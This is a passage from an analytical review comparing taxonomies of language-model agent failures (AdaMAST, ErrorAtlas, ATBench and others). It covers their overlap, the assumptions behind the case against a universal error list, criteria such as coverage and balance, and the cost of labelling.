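AdaMAST produced very different lists of error categories for six domains, including mathematics, programming and a simulated marketplace. Pairs of lists had an average overlap of 0.14, measured as the number of categories they shared divided by the number of distinct categories across both. Two lists of 20 categories with that overlap would share about five. Mapping the lists onto a common set of broad failures, such as repeating the same steps, raised the overlap to 0.50. Some of the variation may come from the method rather than the domains, since ErrorMap produced different categories from the same benchmarks when the model and sample changed. Comparing two AdaMAST lists built for the same system would show how much the method contributes.

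The strongest evidence for AdaMAST is that it improved agents' work. In one experiment, two agent programs, Claude Code and SWE-agent, paused while repairing software and checked their recent steps for known failures. Both worked on the same 50 tasks.

| What the agent checked against | Claude Code, tasks solved | SWE-agent, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 64.0% | 50% |
| Its own free-text reflection | Not tested | 60% |
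| MAST | 67.3% | 68% |
| AdaMAST | 70.7% | 70% |

AdaMAST and MAST differed by one task for SWE-agent and by five attempts out of 150 for Claude Code. Much of the benefit came from having a list of named failures, and for SWE-agent a fixed list provided most of that benefit.

A test on another benchmark gives more reason to doubt that a close fit between categories and tasks matters much. A selector used the categories to help choose the best of five attempts at each task. For all three agent programs, categories derived from olympiad problems did at least as well as those derived from the tasks themselves. The selector also used general clues, such as error counts, which may have hidden the effect of the categories. When a model used the categories directly to redesign agents, categories from the wrong domain did 2.2 to 4.5 points worse on average, but that test had only 40 questions.

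Local lists also make it harder to track progress. As the olympiad system redesigned itself, its taxonomy shrank from 36 categories to 16. Dropping obsolete categories makes sense when the goal is to repair the system, but a developer who wants to know whether errors became rarer has to label errors from the old and new versions with the same list.

### What the case against a universal list assumes

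*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) makes a theoretical case for working locally. It argues that no finite set of fixes can cover every use of language models, but that a bounded deployment has a small, recurring set of failures. A deployment is bounded when its tasks, users, documents, rules and standards of acceptance stay fixed for a period. Reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is an example, and adding other jurisdictions may create a new deployment.

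Their conclusions depend on these assumptions:

| Assumed | What follows |
|---|---|
| Open-ended use always produces another kind of failure that the existing fixes miss | No finite set of fixes keeps every kind of failure below a chosen error rate |
| In a bounded deployment, new kinds of failure appear ever more slowly, up to a limit | Finding rare kinds takes exponentially more examples |
| A few kinds cause most errors, and each has an effective fix | A small set of fixes can reach a target error rate per difficult decision |

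The first conclusion nearly restates its assumption, and it concerns fixes rather than labels. A broad category such as "factual error" can hold endlessly many failures that need different fixes, so the argument doesn't rule out a finite general taxonomy. It also doesn't show that the uncovered failures are common. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that together they could be a tiny share of errors.

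The second assumption has a formula. After examining T failures, researchers will have found at most

A + σ ln T

kinds, until they reach the deployment's limit. A and σ are constants for that deployment. Arbuzov and colleagues set A to 0 and estimate σ at up to 1.85 from published taxonomies, including ErrorAtlas. If the formula held exactly at that value, finding five more kinds would take about 15 times as many failures.

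However, ErrorMap's settings allowed no more than 25 categories at each level, so its 17 categories are weak evidence of a natural limit. Li, Bahsoon and Chen divided 1,593 agent failures into 65 types, although the formula with those constants would allow only 14. The failures came from many deployments, so this result doesn't refute the assumption, but it shows how much the count depends on how finely researchers divide failures. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that published categories are only a proxy for the real kinds of failure. They also say nobody has published the necessary test, which is to count how many new kinds appear as a sample grows.

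For the third conclusion, they rank the kinds of failure by frequency and assume that fixing the m most common of C kinds removes a share ln m / ln C of the errors. If e is the current error rate per difficult decision and ε is the target, the number of fixes needed is

m ≥ C^(1 − ε/e)

With 17 kinds of error, halving the error rate takes 17^0.5, or about 4.1, fixes, which rounds up to five. This estimate fits ErrorAtlas well, since its five largest categories contain 53.6% of the errors. But it assumes that each fix eliminates its whole category, and few do. Software that allows only validly formatted output can eliminate format errors, but in ErrorAtlas's largest category, missing required elements, it removes only the structural errors.

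The target also applies to single decisions rather than whole tasks. An agent with a 1% error rate on each of 50 difficult decisions would get all 50 right about 61% of the time.

### Criteria for judging a taxonomy

The best-defined criteria come from language teaching. Zou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors*, compared four taxonomies of learners' mistakes in English on 487 sentences with one error each. They measured:

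- Exclusivity, or whether an error fits only one category. A language model suggests likely categories with its confidence in each, and the score falls when more than one exceeds 0.7.
- Coverage, the share of errors that fit a category other than "other".
- Balance, or how evenly the errors are spread across the categories.
- Usability, or how accurately models apply the categories and how well human annotators agree.

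If p_i is the share of errors in category i and m is the number of categories, then

balance = −Σ p_i log p_i / log m

A score of 1 means that every category is equally common, and 0 means that all errors are in one.

No taxonomy scored best on every measure. One from 2017 had the best coverage (98%) and the highest average kappa (0.80), while one from 2023 had the best exclusivity (0.85) and balance (0.88). A taxonomy from 1974 covered only 16% of the errors, yet annotators using it reached a kappa of 0.63, so people can evidently agree fairly well on a scheme that leaves most errors unclassified.

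Exclusivity is the least dependable of these measures because it varies with the model. The 1974 taxonomy scored 0.77 with one small model and 0.10 with another. Balance is easier to calculate, and ErrorAtlas's published shares give it a balance of about 0.92. However, low balance does not always mean that a taxonomy is flawed, because a model that mostly makes one kind of mistake should produce a low score. Low balance is more useful as a reason to check for a catch-all category, such as "mistranslation" in the Arabic study.

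A taxonomy meant for repairs should also predict which fixes will work. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes this a design rule and sorts failures by system layer, so that each class goes to a particular team and implies its own remedy. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports that sorting by location failed in one working agent system because the same mechanism, such as copied code that suppressed error messages, kept appearing in unrelated jobs. One scan of all the code could find every instance. The two approaches may be compatible, since a layer can identify who should make a repair and a mechanism suggests what to change. But the agent system's operators, one person and an AI, did all the sorting, with no independent annotators.

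To test a scheme fairly, researchers would first label new failures, then predict the best fix from each label, and then try several fixes on every failure. Kim and colleagues came closest to this with their labels for wrong answers, which were better at predicting where common correction methods would fail than at predicting what would work instead.

### Comparing the proposals

| Criterion | General list (ErrorAtlas) | Several labels (ATBench) | Local lists (AdaMAST) |
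|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | One label per error, but neighbouring categories barely tested | One label per axis, with some overlap within axes | Models remove duplicates |
| Coverage | 95.2% of its own sample | Unknown for real failures | At least 70% required |
| Balance | About 0.92 | Reflects the designers' choice of runs | A fifth of categories cover 60–80% of failures |
| Agreement | Tested only with models | Students matched 67–85% of labels | Kappa of 0.682 with experts, on three areas |
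| Prediction of fixes | Untested | Untested | Helped agents, slightly more than MAST did |
| Main cost | About 7,200 model calls | Human audit of 1,000 runs | At least 17 model calls per system, plus agreement rounds |

ErrorAtlas is the easiest of the three to apply across benchmarks, and ATBench keeps the most information about each event. AdaMAST has the best evidence of practical benefit, but its lists are the hardest to compare.

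Human labelling is the largest expense. Barke and colleagues spent about 22 minutes on each agent run. At the $50 an hour that Zou and colleagues paid their annotators, labelling 1,000 similar runs once would cost about $18,000. ErrorAtlas took about three hours of computing, which is why automatic labels are appealing even though they are less well validated.

A crosswalk can save some of this work when taxonomies differ only in names or levels of detail. It could merge TRAIL's two duplicate categories, or add up AdaMAST's local categories under their three headings. But it cannot supply information that nobody recorded. An ErrorAtlas "factual error" might have caused any of ATBench's harms or none, and comparing definitions cannot show which. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* likewise argues that errors, harms and risks are not interchangeable units.

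Where a crosswalk is possible, labelling the same events under both taxonomies is more reliable than matching definitions, as the two attempts to match Li, Bahsoon and Chen's types to MAST showed. At Barke and colleagues' pace, labelling 50 shared runs under a second taxonomy would take about 18 hours. Fifty runs would be enough to check how the common categories correspond, but they might not include the rare ones.
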